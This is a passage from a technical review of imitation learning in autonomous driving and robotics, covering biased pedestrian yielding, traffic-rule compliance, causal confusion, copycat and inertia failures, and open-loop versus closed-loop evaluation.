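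Part of the difference could come from how people crossed. Drivers failed to yield in 34.5% of encounters with people crossing illegally, and Black pedestrians and those who looked homeless crossed illegally more often. *Unyielding Bias* (Wolman, 2025) reports that darker-skinned people and those who looked homeless still received less consideration after the researchers accounted for illegal crossing. The study covered only two intersections in one city, so it provides limited evidence of how drivers behave elsewhere.

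Chandra Bhat, who led the project, told Wolman that a driverless car trained on this footage "would replicate what we're seeing now". The team didn't train such a car, and whether this prediction comes true depends on how the policy picks its actions. A policy that samples would yield about as unequally as the drivers did, if its inputs include what they saw. In contrast to the stop sign case, a policy that always takes the most common action would yield to everybody, because drivers yielded in most encounters with every group, unless it could distinguish particular situations in which most drivers don't yield.

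The same bias could also enter through language models. Some researchers use general-purpose models to guide driving decisions, hoping that the models' common sense will cover situations missing from the driving records. For *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took images from driving datasets in which a pedestrian was about to cross and turned them into 3,157 written scenes with no personal details. They then added a description of the pedestrian, varying nothing else, and asked four language models whether the car should stop.

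Three of the models nearly always stopped, although some small differences were statistically significant. Llama-3.1 stopped for 95% of pedestrians described as paralysed and at least 99.6% of those in every other disability category. Qwen-3 varied far more, stopping in 92% of scenes that gave no gender, 61% of those with a woman, and only 10% of those with a paralysed pedestrian. This last figure might partly reflect an odd scene, since the model may treat a paralysed person as unlikely to walk into the road, but that would still be a dangerous mistake with a wheelchair user.

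Models that take images were harder to test because photographs of different people also differ in other ways. The researchers first asked each model whether the pedestrian meant to cross and whether the car had to stop to let them cross safely. If the model answered yes to both, they asked it whether the car should stop and, separately, what sort of person it saw. Qwen-2.5-VL answered that the car should stop for 7% of pedestrians it classified as having fair skin and 0% of those it classified as having dark skin. SPHINX showed the opposite pattern, with 20% for people it classified as Black and 10% for people it classified as white. Typical stopping rates ranged from 1% to 30% across models, even though each model had already answered that the car had to stop for these pedestrians to cross safely.

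These biases probably did not come from human driving. None of the models learned from driving records as the company's car does, and some of their biases are the opposite of drivers' biases. The Austin drivers yielded slightly more often to women, while Qwen-3 stopped least often for them. Yoldas and colleagues do not determine the causes. The models might have absorbed attitudes from human text, or they might react just to the mention of a trait. Whatever the cause, removing personal details before the model decides could help, because on average the models stopped more often when the scene gave none.

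### Planners that never learned the signs

A car can also break a rule because nothing in its design represents that rule. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) is a simulated test covering 34 traffic signs on real road layouts from Moscow. Software checks for violations while the planner, the part of the system that decides where the car goes, drives through each scene. In many scenes, breaking the rule offers an advantage. In the routing tests, for example, the shortest route to the destination uses a prohibited road, but a longer legal route is available.

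The main score is the share of scenes in which the planner both obeys the sign and reaches its destination.

| Planner | How its designers made it | Reached the destination | Obeyed the sign and arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Fixed formula for following other cars | 66.4% | 7.2% |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 2.9% |
| PlanT-2 | Imitation learning | 56.1% | 5.9% |
| PlanT-2, retrained | Imitation of rule-following planners | 74.8% | 72.3% |

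PlanT-2's 5.9% is not evidence that it copied bad habits, because IDM, which was not trained by imitation, did about as badly. The standard planners had no explicit access to the rules, so a planner may have failed only because it had no way to take the sign into account. CaRL reached its destination more often than any other standard planner but had the lowest score for doing so legally, which shows that the usual measures of driving are a poor guide to compliance.

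The retraining result is more informative about imitation. Smirnova and colleagues added explicit constraints to eight planners, such as braking hard before a stop line, and ran them through the training scenes. They kept only successful, legal drives, favouring fast and comfortable ones, which left 36,828 demonstrations. They trained PlanT-2 on most of these and also gave it the identity of each sign as an input. Its sign compliance rose to 96.6%, and in most of its remaining failures the car obeyed the sign but never reached its destination.

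To check that the planner was using the signs, the researchers replayed 580 scenes with the signs' identities hidden but the plates left in place as unlabeled objects. Compliance fell from 90.3% to 28.9%. Imitation can therefore teach a car to follow traffic signs if the demonstrators follow them and the policy receives each sign's identity. In this test, the simulator supplied the identities directly. A real car has to recognize the sign first, and the Belgian test suggests that it must then also determine the correct limit.

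### Should a car follow the law or the traffic?

Fixing a violation also requires agreement that the car should not commit it, but companies, regulators and road users disagree about that. Some argue that a car is safer if it behaves as human drivers expect, even when that means breaking a rule.

Tesla makes this case for speed, arguing that matching the surrounding traffic reduces the risk that comes from driving much slower than everyone else. To support its request, it examined 708 random samples from Europe in which its car was exceeding the detected speed limit. It excluded samples at low speeds, and in 98% of the remaining 680, the car was no faster than the median of the vehicles around it.

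However, every sample had at least one other vehicle nearby travelling in the same direction, so the study can't show what the car does on an empty street outside a school. It also compares the car with drivers who may be speeding, so it shows that the car follows common practice but not whether that practice is safe. It doesn't estimate how many crashes driving at the legal limit would have caused or prevented.

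Waymo's argument is more about getting through the city. Ludwick pointed out to Bindley that the rule against crossing a double yellow line can conflict with the rule against obstructing traffic. A car that waits behind a delivery truck until the driver has finished unloading obeys the first rule but breaks the second. This is a good argument for crossing the line when the way is clear, but not for rolling through a stop sign, where no other rule requires the car to keep moving.

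Both companies also point to their overall safety records. Waymo reported that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers. Tesla reports that major collisions are 40% to 69% less frequent with FSD than in its manually driven cars with active safety features. These figures are relevant to whether the cars should be allowed at all, but they don't show whether breaking a particular rule makes the cars safer. A car with quick reactions and constant attention could have fewer crashes despite its speeding.

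The Tesla comparison also has problems. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide studies do not control for traffic density, weather or time of day, and drivers may switch FSD on when conditions are easy. A human supervisor can also prevent a crash that the system would have caused. A letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) calls the analysis behind Tesla's safety claims weak and misleading.

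The case for following the law is partly physical, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car at 44 km/h needs a little over twice the braking distance of a car at 30 km/h, not counting reaction time. Cities create 30 km/h zones for pedestrians and cyclists, who gain nothing from a car matching the speed of other speeding cars. If many automated cars match the traffic, they also become part of the traffic that others match, which could help keep speeds above the limit.

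Predictability can also be a reason for cars to follow the law strictly. One pedestrian told Bindley that he preferred this behavior from Waymo's cars after one accelerated just as he had cleared its path. Another resident admitted to rolling through stop signs when it was safe, and disliked waiting behind a car that stopped fully on an empty street. But she didn't entirely trust a driverless car to judge when the risk was low. A full stop makes that judgement less critical because it gives the car more time to detect a cyclist it missed at first.

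European authorities have disagreed about whether to allow Tesla's FSD. Sweden's Transport Administration urged the EU to reject it unless Tesla disables the feature that lets it break posted speed limits, according to newmobility.news' *La Suède demande à l'UE de rejeter le système FSD de Tesla* (2026). According to OECD's *France Blocks Tesla FSD Over AI Safety Concerns* (2026), France refused to allow the system, partly because of concerns about speeding. Denmark and other Nordic countries objected to how FSD handles speed limits, but Denmark approved it two months later after reviewing the Dutch documentation, according to EVXL's *Tesla FSD Supervised Wins Belgium And Denmark Approvals In 48 Hours* (2026).

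The authorities that approved the system rely heavily on the driver. RDW, the Dutch vehicle regulator, tested it for more than a year and a half and concluded that correct use makes roads safer, with the driver responsible throughout. The Flemish transport ministry made the same argument when Claims Journal reported on the Belgian test. But a driver can correct the car's speed only if they know the real limit, and the screen often showed the wrong one. The argument also fails for driverless taxis, which have no driver to hold responsible. As of December 2025, police in California could not ticket such a car, though a change in the law was coming.

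## Causal confusion, or acting on a cue that only accompanied the demonstrator's choice

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, a brake light on a car's dashboard. The paper describes two hypothetical policies trained on the same drives, one with the dashboard in view and one with it covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second can drive. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking and not a reason for it, so the car can fail to brake for a pedestrian in clear view.

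A policy that copies the brake light can score higher on recorded driving than one that looks for pedestrians. Suppose a camera records ten images a second for 100 seconds, and the driver brakes for five pedestrians, four seconds each time. The light in each image shows whether the driver was braking one image earlier. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on makes two mistakes per pedestrian, because it starts braking one image late and stops one image late. That is 10 mistakes in 1,000 images, or 99% accuracy. A policy that looks for pedestrians but misjudges 2% of images at random scores 98%.

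On the road, the less accurate policy stops for pedestrians, though it makes a momentary mistake every five seconds or so. The more accurate policy never stops for them, because the light is off when the car sets out, so the policy doesn't brake and the light stays off. The more accurate policy would still score higher on an open-loop test.

### Seeing the light and switching it on

De Haan and colleagues describe the problem with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. *X* is what the car observes at one moment, split into components such as the pedestrian and the light, and *A* is the driver's action. Components with an arrow to *A* are causes, and the rest, including the light, are nuisance variables.

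A third element, *Z*, stands for the previous moment's observation and action, and has arrows to the components of *X*. It is a confounder, a common cause that can make two things occur together when neither affects the other. For example, a pedestrian was in the road a moment ago and the driver braked, which turned on the light. The pedestrian is still there, so the driver is still braking. The light and the current braking therefore occur together, with no arrow between them.

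This is why seeing a variable differs from setting it, which the notation writes as do(*X*). In the example, the light is on in 200 images and the driver brakes in 195 of them. Now suppose an engineer disconnects the bulb from the brake and switches it on and off at random. The driver ignores it, and brakes in 200 images out of 1,000 whether it is on or off:

$$p(\text{brake}\mid \text{light on}) = \tfrac{195}{200} = 0.975 \qquad p(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{light on})) = \tfrac{200}{1000} = 0.2$$

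A policy that has learned the first number does badly once it controls the car, because the light then depends on the policy's own choices rather than the driver's.

Under mild assumptions, de Haan and colleagues prove that a model gives the right answer however the observations are set only if it has the right causal graph. Setting a component of the observation cuts the arrows that lead into it, so the light and the action are no longer related through the previous moment. Only components with their own arrow to the action are still related to it. Two models that give the same answers for every setting must therefore agree on which components are causes.

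Standard statistical methods try to work out the graph from recordings alone. One test for a cause is whether a component still carries information about the action once the previous moment is known. The researchers tried this on MountainCar, a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, after adding the previous action to its inputs. The figures are in bits:

| Component | Information about the action | Information left once the previous moment is known |
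|---|---|---|
| First cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action (nuisance) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

The nuisance variable is more informative than one of the real causes. In the last column, almost no information remains for any component, so the method would identify none of them as a cause. It fails because the previous state and action already determine the car's current state. In real driving, much of each observation can also be predicted from the moment before, so the researchers concluded that finding the causes requires intervening.

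### More information, worse results

To produce the fault on purpose, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of five simulated tasks. The tasks were MountainCar, Hopper (a one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, where a small number in the corner of the screen showed the previous action. For comparison, they trained identical networks on the same demonstrations without this added input.

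All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those that received the previous action as an input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or failed completely. In Pong, adding the previous action lowered both the prediction error and the score in play.

The demonstrators in these tests were programs trained by reinforcement learning. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, repeated the Atari test with human players on 15 games. Showing the model the previous action lowered the average score of plain behaviour cloning in every game, by about 1% in Freeway and 64% in DemonAttack.

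The researchers planted the misleading cue in all these experiments. For a case where it arose more naturally, de Haan and colleagues turned to driving results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019). Wang, Devin and colleagues had trained policies on 2.5 million frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's navigation system as the demonstrator. Each policy received the view from the windscreen and a simplified overhead picture of nearby cars and pedestrians. Some versions of the picture also showed the path the car had just taken.

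| Overhead picture | Past path shown | Prediction error on held-out data | Distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the direction of travel | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| Facing the direction of travel | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |
| North at the top | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 6.60 |
| North at the top | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 2.46 |

Both papers call the prediction error "perplexity", but it is the average negative log probability of the demonstrator's action (true perplexity can't fall below 1). An error of 0.834 means the policy typically gave that action a probability of about 43%, and 0.989 means about 37%. The policy with the past path therefore predicted better but crashed nearly twice as often.

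De Haan and colleagues reproduce only the first pair of rows, which they regard as strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic settings. The collision rates in those rows varied a lot (6.49 ± 5.72, against 3.38 ± 2.55), but the second pair shows the same pattern. Wang and colleagues themselves attribute the pattern to overfitting, meaning the policy fitted the demonstrator's situations too closely. The comparison doesn't show what information the policy took from the past path. Extra input can also hurt for other reasons. Adding a road map raised the collision rate in both views without improving the predictions.

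### Does the fault lie in causes or in data?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the diagnosis of causal confusion. They found no true confounder in these experimental setups, because the policy can observe all the relevant variables. In that case, behaviour cloning learns the right policy if it has unlimited data covering every situation and a network flexible enough to fit it.

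The brake light illustrates their point. The gap between 0.975 and 0.2 exists only for a policy that uses the light alone. For a policy that also uses the pedestrian, observing the light and setting it give the same probability of braking, since the driver brakes for a pedestrian whether or not the light is on. The recordings contain the images needed to learn this, with five showing a pedestrian and no light and five showing the light still on after the pedestrian has gone.

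A real network may still rely on the light, because it is easy to detect and the ten awkward images barely affect the average. It then makes its errors when braking has to begin. Spencer and colleagues describe the result as distribution shift made worse by feedback, because each wrong action changes the next input and makes the same mistake more likely.

They seem to be right about the mathematics of the brake light as described here. The experiments partly fit their account too, since more demonstrations closed the gap in some tasks. They accept that a hidden common cause would be different, and would spoil the policy even with unlimited data. For the company, the dispute matters mainly for the choice of remedy. If the trouble is the shift in situations, the company can correct for the shift and keep all the inputs. Deleting inputs can do harm, because a policy often needs to know its past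 actions to move smoothly.

### A search for the right inputs

De Haan and colleagues try to identify which components of the observation caused the demonstrator's choice and ignore the rest. With *n* components there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, more than a billion for 30 components, so training a separate policy for each set is impractical. They instead train one network that can act as the policy for any of the sets.

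At each training step, the computer draws a random string *G* of *n* zeros and ones, and hides every component whose digit is zero. The network *f* receives what is left, along with *G* itself, so that it can distinguish a hidden component from one whose value happens to be zero. Training minimises the average prediction error ℓ over all these random choices:

$$\mathbb{E}_G\big[\ell\big(f([X \odot G,\; G]),\, A\big)\big]$$

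The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each component by its digit. After training, an engineer can feed the network any string and get a policy that uses only the chosen inputs.

The next step is to find the best string. One method runs the policies and measures how well they do:

1. Give each component a weight, starting at zero.
2. Draw a string, favouring components with high weights, and run its policy for one episode.
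3. Record the total reward, and refit the weights so that they predict the rewards seen so far.
4. Repeat, then keep the string that the final weights make most probable.

This assumes each component independently adds to or subtracts from the score, so the search estimates only *n* weights instead of 2ⁿ scores.

In the other method, the researchers run a mixture of the policies, pick out the situations where the actions differ most from string to string, and ask what the demonstrator would do there. They then choose the string whose policy best matches the answers. In the car example, the policies would differ when a pedestrian is in the road and the light is off.

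On MountainCar and Hopper, the search found the correct causes within tens of episodes of running the policies. The resulting policy performed nearly as well as one that was never given the previous action. GAIL, which adjusts a policy over many trial runs until its behaviour resembles the demonstrator's, avoided the fault on Hopper but needed about 1,500 episodes.

The Atari games were harder because a screen doesn't come divided into components. The researchers first trained another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 values, which reduced performance somewhat. In Pong and UpNDown, the search matched a policy that used the same compression but had no misleading number on the screen. In Enduro, the search improved performance but still fell short of that policy. In Pong, the researchers also randomly replaced the parts of the image that the search had marked as irrelevant. This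 changed the misleading number but left the ball and paddles in place.

Asking the demonstrator helped on MountainCar and Hopper, and took far fewer questions than DAgger, the standard method of interactive correction. It did not help on the Atari games because, according to the researchers, agreement with the demonstrator is an imperfect proxy for the game's score.

The search also depends on inputs that keep causes and nuisance variables separate, because no subset of mixed inputs can keep the causes and leave out the rest. To test this, the researchers scrambled MountainCar's inputs so that each one combined several of the originals. The average reward fell from −137 to −145 when they searched by running policies, and from −140 to −165 when they asked the demonstrator.

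For a real car, running the policies requires a reward and means letting some of the bad ones drive, at least in a simulator. Even a successful search won't correct a fault copied from the demonstrators. If drivers roll through a stop sign because the road is clear, a policy with the right inputs will do so for the same reason.

### Finding the causes without a reward

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, avoid both the reward and the questions by choosing the starting state of each demonstration at random. Almost everything later in a demonstration is related through a shared past, but randomizing the start breaks that link at the first moment.

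They then run two statistical tests on each component of the observation. One checks whether the component depends on some part of the starting state, and the other checks whether that part is related to what the demonstrator does over the next few steps. If no part of the state passes both tests, they hide the component permanently.

One test of the method used a pole balanced on a cart, with a coloured square in the image showing the previous action. The square's colour had almost no relation to the random starting positions, so the method hid it. Its policy performed nearly as well as one trained on images where a person had covered the square. On a two-jointed arm, the method beat plain behaviour cloning but did worse than covering the cue by hand, probably because the compressed image still mixed the cue with useful information.

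Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with enough demonstrations, the method won't hide a true cause from the learner, although it may leave a nuisance variable visible. The proof assumes, among other things, that the demonstrator follows the same policy throughout and is not misled by irrelevant cues. Experimenters must also be able to start the task from a wide range of states, which is easier with a simulated cart than with a real car in traffic.

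People can also indicate the causes themselves, sometimes without extra effort. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tracked players' eyes and trained the network to concentrate its internal activity where the players had looked. When the screen showed the previous action, which is a misleading cue, this raised scores by 27% on average over plain behaviour cloning. But it reached the level of plain cloning without that cue in only 4 of the 15 games. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) reports that some devices for controlling a robot draw people's gaze away from the objects and towards the robot's hand, and that gaze-based training can then do worse than training without gaze.

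In *CIVIL* (2025), Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues ask teachers to point out what matters. Their example is a robot that learns to pick up a cup with a bowl always beside it. Say the bowl is always 20 cm to the left. If *c* and *b* are the positions of the cup and the bowl, every policy of the form

$$\text{target} = \alpha c + (1-\alpha)(b+20)$$

reaches the cup in every demonstration, whatever the value of α. Move the bowl 10 cm and leave the cup where it is, and the robot misses by 10(1 − α) cm. Only α = 1 is safe.

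Before demonstrating, the teacher sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter, then names relevant objects aloud while guiding the robot. In the first of two training phases, software blacks out everything in the images except the marked or named objects, and a network learns to estimate the markers' positions and to copy the teacher's actions. In the second, another network learns to extract the same information from the full images, so the robot needs no markers or spoken hints when it works alone.

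Ten people taught a real robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes, each gave about 9 demonstrations with markers and speech, or about 11 without. The researchers trained a separate policy on each kind of data, using roughly seven minutes of pooled demonstrations for each. The policy with markers and speech succeeded more than 77% of the time, compared with about 40% for plain behaviour cloning.

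That is a large gain for the same teaching time, though the test included only ten people, eight of whom had dealt with robots before. The test also doesn't isolate causal confusion, because the markers give the robot exact positions, which would help even in a scene without misleading objects. And teachers can mark only what they know they are responding to. They can easily mark a cup, but a driver may not be able to name what made them slow down.

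Engineers can also change the recordings. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. Each movement occurred more often with one background colour, and the policy learned to rely on the colour. A method called Cupid traced the failures to demonstrations of a horizontal pull against a white background. After the researchers rebalanced the data, the robot succeeded 84% of the time. A rival method attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was the correct cue for choosing the movement.

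Sometimes the policy needs more information to identify what caused the demonstrator's action. *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (2025) describes a robot that pulls objects out of a tightly packed space. The demonstrator moved away when the arm pressed too hard on one side. A policy without force sensors could only associate that reaction with how the scene looked, so it repeated the reaction when the same view returned without the pressure. Adding force sensors let the policy detect the pressure itself, which made the robot gentler.

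To choose among these remedies, engineers need to know what a policy relies on. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, blur random patches of the camera image and measure how much the robot's planned action changes. They then calculate the share of the most influential patches that show things irrelevant to the task, such as walls or reflections. Across 41 simulated tasks, the vision-language-action model π0.5 tended to succeed less often on tasks where this share was higher (a correlation of −0.77). Familiarity could explain part of the correlation, because only 18 of the tasks were in the training data. The method also needs labels for the irrelevant regions, and exact labels are available in a simulator but not in a real kitchen or street.

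## Repeating the last action and reading the scene instead of the task

Engineers can cover a dashboard light, but many misleading cues come with information the policy needs. A driving policy needs the car's speed, which also reveals what the driver was just doing. A robot has to see the room it works in, but a familiar room can reveal which job the demonstrator did there.

### The car that never sets off again

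In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained policies on recordings from CARLA, a driving simulator. The demonstrator was a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian and obeyed the rules of the road, so the policies had few bad habits to copy. Each policy received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". Some of the cars driven by these policies stopped, for instance at a red light, and did not start again. The researchers call this the inertia problem.

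Suppose the demonstrator waits 30 seconds at each red light while the camera records ten images a second. Each stop produces 300 images of a stationary car, and the demonstrator presses the accelerator in only one of them. A policy that relies on speed alone learns to accelerate from a stop with probability 1/300. It never sets off if it always takes the most probable action, but if it samples its actions, it sets off after 30 seconds on average, whatever colour the light is.

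In CARLA, the share of test drives that ended with the car standing still rose with the amount of training data. The researchers compared 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, all from one simulated town, and 10 hours gave the best results in most conditions. The extra hours were mostly situations that were already common.

As a remedy, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the image-processing network to estimate the car's speed. This led it to detect cues related to speed, such as a clear road or a green light, and reduced its dependence on the speed reading. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and some cars still got stuck.

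*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a trade-off in which a car that uses more throttle gets stuck less often but drives faster and is more likely to hit something.

### Hiding the past, or part of it

Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale described a similar problem in *ChauffeurNet* (2018), a few months before the CARLA study. They trained a policy on about 60 days of real driving. Its input was a picture of the road from above, with the car's path over the previous eight seconds drawn as a trail of dots. Human drivers slow down before they reach a stop sign, so the trail in the training data shows the car already slowing, and the policy can learn to stop only when it sees this. A policy that has learned this never starts to slow when it drives alone, so it never stops.

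The researchers deleted the trail, except for the current position, from a random half of the training examples, so the network had to learn other cues for slowing down. They also cut long stationary periods from the recordings. The finished model behaved correctly in every test on 20 scenes with and without a stop sign. This is good evidence that the model responds to the sign, but it doesn't show how much the deletion contributed, because every version they compared included it.

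*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) named this the copycat problem and showed that it arises without a planted cue. The experiments hid the joint speeds of six simulated robots, so a policy needed at least two successive observations to work out how it was moving. But those observations also revealed the previous action.

To detect copying, researchers trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the demonstrator's. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the network's average squared error was 0.0011 for the clone's actions and 0.0086 for the demonstrator's. Some clones of a running robot never started moving.

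Their remedy trains two networks against each other. An encoder *E* turns the recent observations into a set of features, *e*, and the policy *F* picks an action from them. An adversary, *D*, tries to recover the previous action from the same features. Leaving out an extra penalty on the total amount of information in the features, the objective is

$$\min_{E,F}\;\max_{D}\;\; \ell\big(F(e),\,a_t\big)\;-\;\alpha\,\ell\big(D(e,\,a_t),\,a_{t-1}\big)$$

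Here *a_t* is the demonstrator's current action, *a_{t−1}* the previous one, ℓ the prediction error and α the weight on the adversarial term. Training adjusts the adversary to reduce its prediction error and the encoder to increase it. Removing all information about the previous action would hurt performance, because the right action usually resembles the last one. The adversary therefore also receives the current action, so the encoder gains nothing by removing information that the two actions share.

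The average score on Hopper rose from 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the demonstrator. On a walking robot it rose from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428, and on a humanoid it rose only from 565 to 671, compared with 4,963. Choosing a policy by its prediction error on held-out demonstrations would have led to the wrong choice. On Hopper, a version with the adversary but without the extra penalty had more than ten times the prediction error of plain cloning, yet more than twice the score.

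Wen and colleagues also tried randomly hiding the older observation, much as Waymo had hidden the trail, but this did worse than plain cloning in five of the six tasks. They suggest that hiding works when the cue is confined to a single input, but that here the cue was spread across the whole observation. Their own method gave no significant improvement with camera images, which matters for cars and most current robots.

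### Scoring well with the cameras off

Researchers often compare driving systems on nuScenes, a collection of recorded city driving. In its usual open-loop test, a planner predicts the car's path over the next three seconds, and the score is the average distance between that path and the one the human driver took. A small network called AD-MLP matched the best planners on this test using only the car's motion and its past path, with no view of the road.

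*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) also removed the past path, because a human driver had produced it. Its Ego-MLP received only the car's speed, acceleration and heading, plus a command such as "go straight". The paper compared Ego-MLP with UniAD and VAD, two leading planners that use cameras, and with a rule that continues straight at the current speed.

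| Planner | Cameras | Planner receives car's motion | Average distance from human path | Predicted paths that hit a kerb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 m | 2.93% |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 m | 2.47% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 m | 1.59% |
| Continue straight | No | Yes | 0.83 m | 8.62% |
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 m | 1.93% |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 m | 3.82% |

When planners are ranked by how closely they match the human driver's path, the one with no view of the road comes first. Even driving straight ahead regardless of the road beats both camera-based planners when they don't receive the car's motion. One reason is that 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving. Another is that the car's current speed already reflects a decision by the human driver. If the driver has begun to brake for a pedestrian, a planner can continue the braking without detecting the pedestrian.

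The researchers then blanked out all of VAD's camera images. Its ability to detect objects fell to zero, but its average distance error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. The collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%. Halving the speed reading raised the distance error to 3.19 metres. With a reading of 100 metres per second, the predicted position after three seconds was 306 metres off, about as far as a car would travel in that time at that speed. A planner should respond to its speed, but it is worrying that the cameras mattered so little.

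A planner's score could even get worse as it learned more about the road. When Li and colleagues trained a simple camera-based planner to recognise map features as well, its average error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres. But its predicted paths hit kerbs less often, and its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. Turns make up only about 13% of the test, so they barely affected the average.

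Waymo's researchers had seen the same conflict in 2018. Their simplest imitation model made smaller open-loop errors than the finished one, but in simulated drives past a parked car it collided about half the time, compared with 10% for the finished model.

### What newer driving tests measure

NAVSIM, a newer open-loop test, scores a planner's predicted four-second path on collisions, departures from the road, near misses, comfort and progress, rather than on its distance from the human's path. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths, whatever the planner does. In Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test, the planner drives 220 short simulated routes among vehicles that react to it.

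*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results from such tests. Among seven planners, UniAD had the smallest distance error but the second-lowest closed-loop score. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance error and closed-loop score, though the seven pairs it lists give about −0.14. With so few planners, neither figure can be distinguished from zero. NAVSIM scores correlated much more strongly with closed-loop scores, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. The main exception was a very cautious planner that came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving, where it lost points for going too slowly.

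An extended version of the NAVSIM score does not penalize a planner for breaking a rule if the human driver broke it too. This is reasonable when the only way past a stopped van is to cross the lane line, but it also means that a planner is not penalized for copying the human's violation.

Open-loop tests still have uses. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research in which closed-loop failures fell predictably as open-loop error fell within one family of designs, though this relationship did not hold between different designs. *DriveE2E* (2025) argues that open-loop scores remain informative if the scenes are difficult and varied enough, but it still considers closed-loop testing essential. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends treating open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators. Researchers can also test for the shortcut directly. *Decoupling Scene Perception and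 Ego Status* (2025) does this by altering the speed reading by different amounts and measuring how much the plan changes.

### Robots that need a memory

The simplest way to keep a policy from copying its past actions is to give it no history as input. According to *BPP* (2026), most high-performing robot policies choose their actions from the current observation alone, and adding earlier observations often makes them worse. *Workspace Models* (2026) adds that robot data is usually too scarce for a policy to learn which parts of a long history matter.

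But some tasks require memory. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) had a simulated robot put a square on a peg and take it off twice, then put it back on and leave it there. The current image doesn't show which round the robot is on.

They also checked whether modern policies still copy themselves. Like Wen and colleagues, they trained a small network to predict each action, this time from just the one before it, and compared its errors:

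$$\text{predictability ratio} = \frac{\text{error on the demonstrator's actions}}{\text{error on the policy's actions}}$$

A ratio above 1 means the policy repeats itself more than the demonstrator did. Older policies that output a single best estimate had ratios above 1. Diffusion policies, which refine random noise into a sequence of actions, had ratios about 10 to 100 times too low. Their actions depended on earlier actions much less than the demonstrator's did, even though the policies received a long history. Removing information about past actions would probably make such a policy worse.

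Torne and colleagues therefore trained diffusion policies to reconstruct their past actions while predicting future ones, which brought the ratio close to the demonstrator's. While running, the robot can also generate several candidate sequences and choose the one whose reconstructed past best matches its actual actions. On average, the training method tripled the success rate of policies with long histories, and reached 80% success on tasks requiring memory where existing methods failed completely.

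*BPP* instead uses a vision-language model to pick out the meaningful moments in the history, and passes only those images to the policy. This gives the policy fewer irrelevant patterns to learn from while still letting it use information about what it has done.

### Following the room instead of the instruction

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three vision-language-action models to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead. The models had all trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pooled robot dataset in which the spoon task came from one laboratory's collection and the Coke can from another's.

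This can happen when recordings from different laboratories are pooled, because each laboratory films its own robot, from its own camera positions, doing its own short list of tasks. The appearance of the room therefore shows which collection a recording came from, which narrows down the task. A policy can then predict the demonstrator's actions well without relying much on the instruction.

Xing and colleagues put this into mathematics for two collections of equal size. Let *u* be the task and *v* something irrelevant, such as the camera's viewpoint. *H* measures the variety of each in bits, and *I* measures how many bits one reveals about the other. If the collections share no tasks and no viewpoints, and the two are unrelated within each collection, then

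$$\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where *C* adds up the variety of tasks and viewpoints inside the two collections. With one task and one viewpoint in each, *C* is 0 and the result is 1, so the viewpoint reveals the task completely. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, *C* is 8 and the result falls to one third.

Even then, the viewpoint still identifies the collection and rules out half of the eight tasks. Removing this clue altogether requires the same tasks and viewpoints to appear in both collections, in fairly similar proportions. Suppose one laboratory uses viewpoint 1 in 90% of its recordings and performs task 1 in 90%, while the other uses viewpoint 2 and performs task 2 equally often. Both collections contain both tasks and both viewpoints, but a policy that guesses task 1 whenever it is given viewpoint 1 will be right 82% of the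 time.

### Which new recordings help

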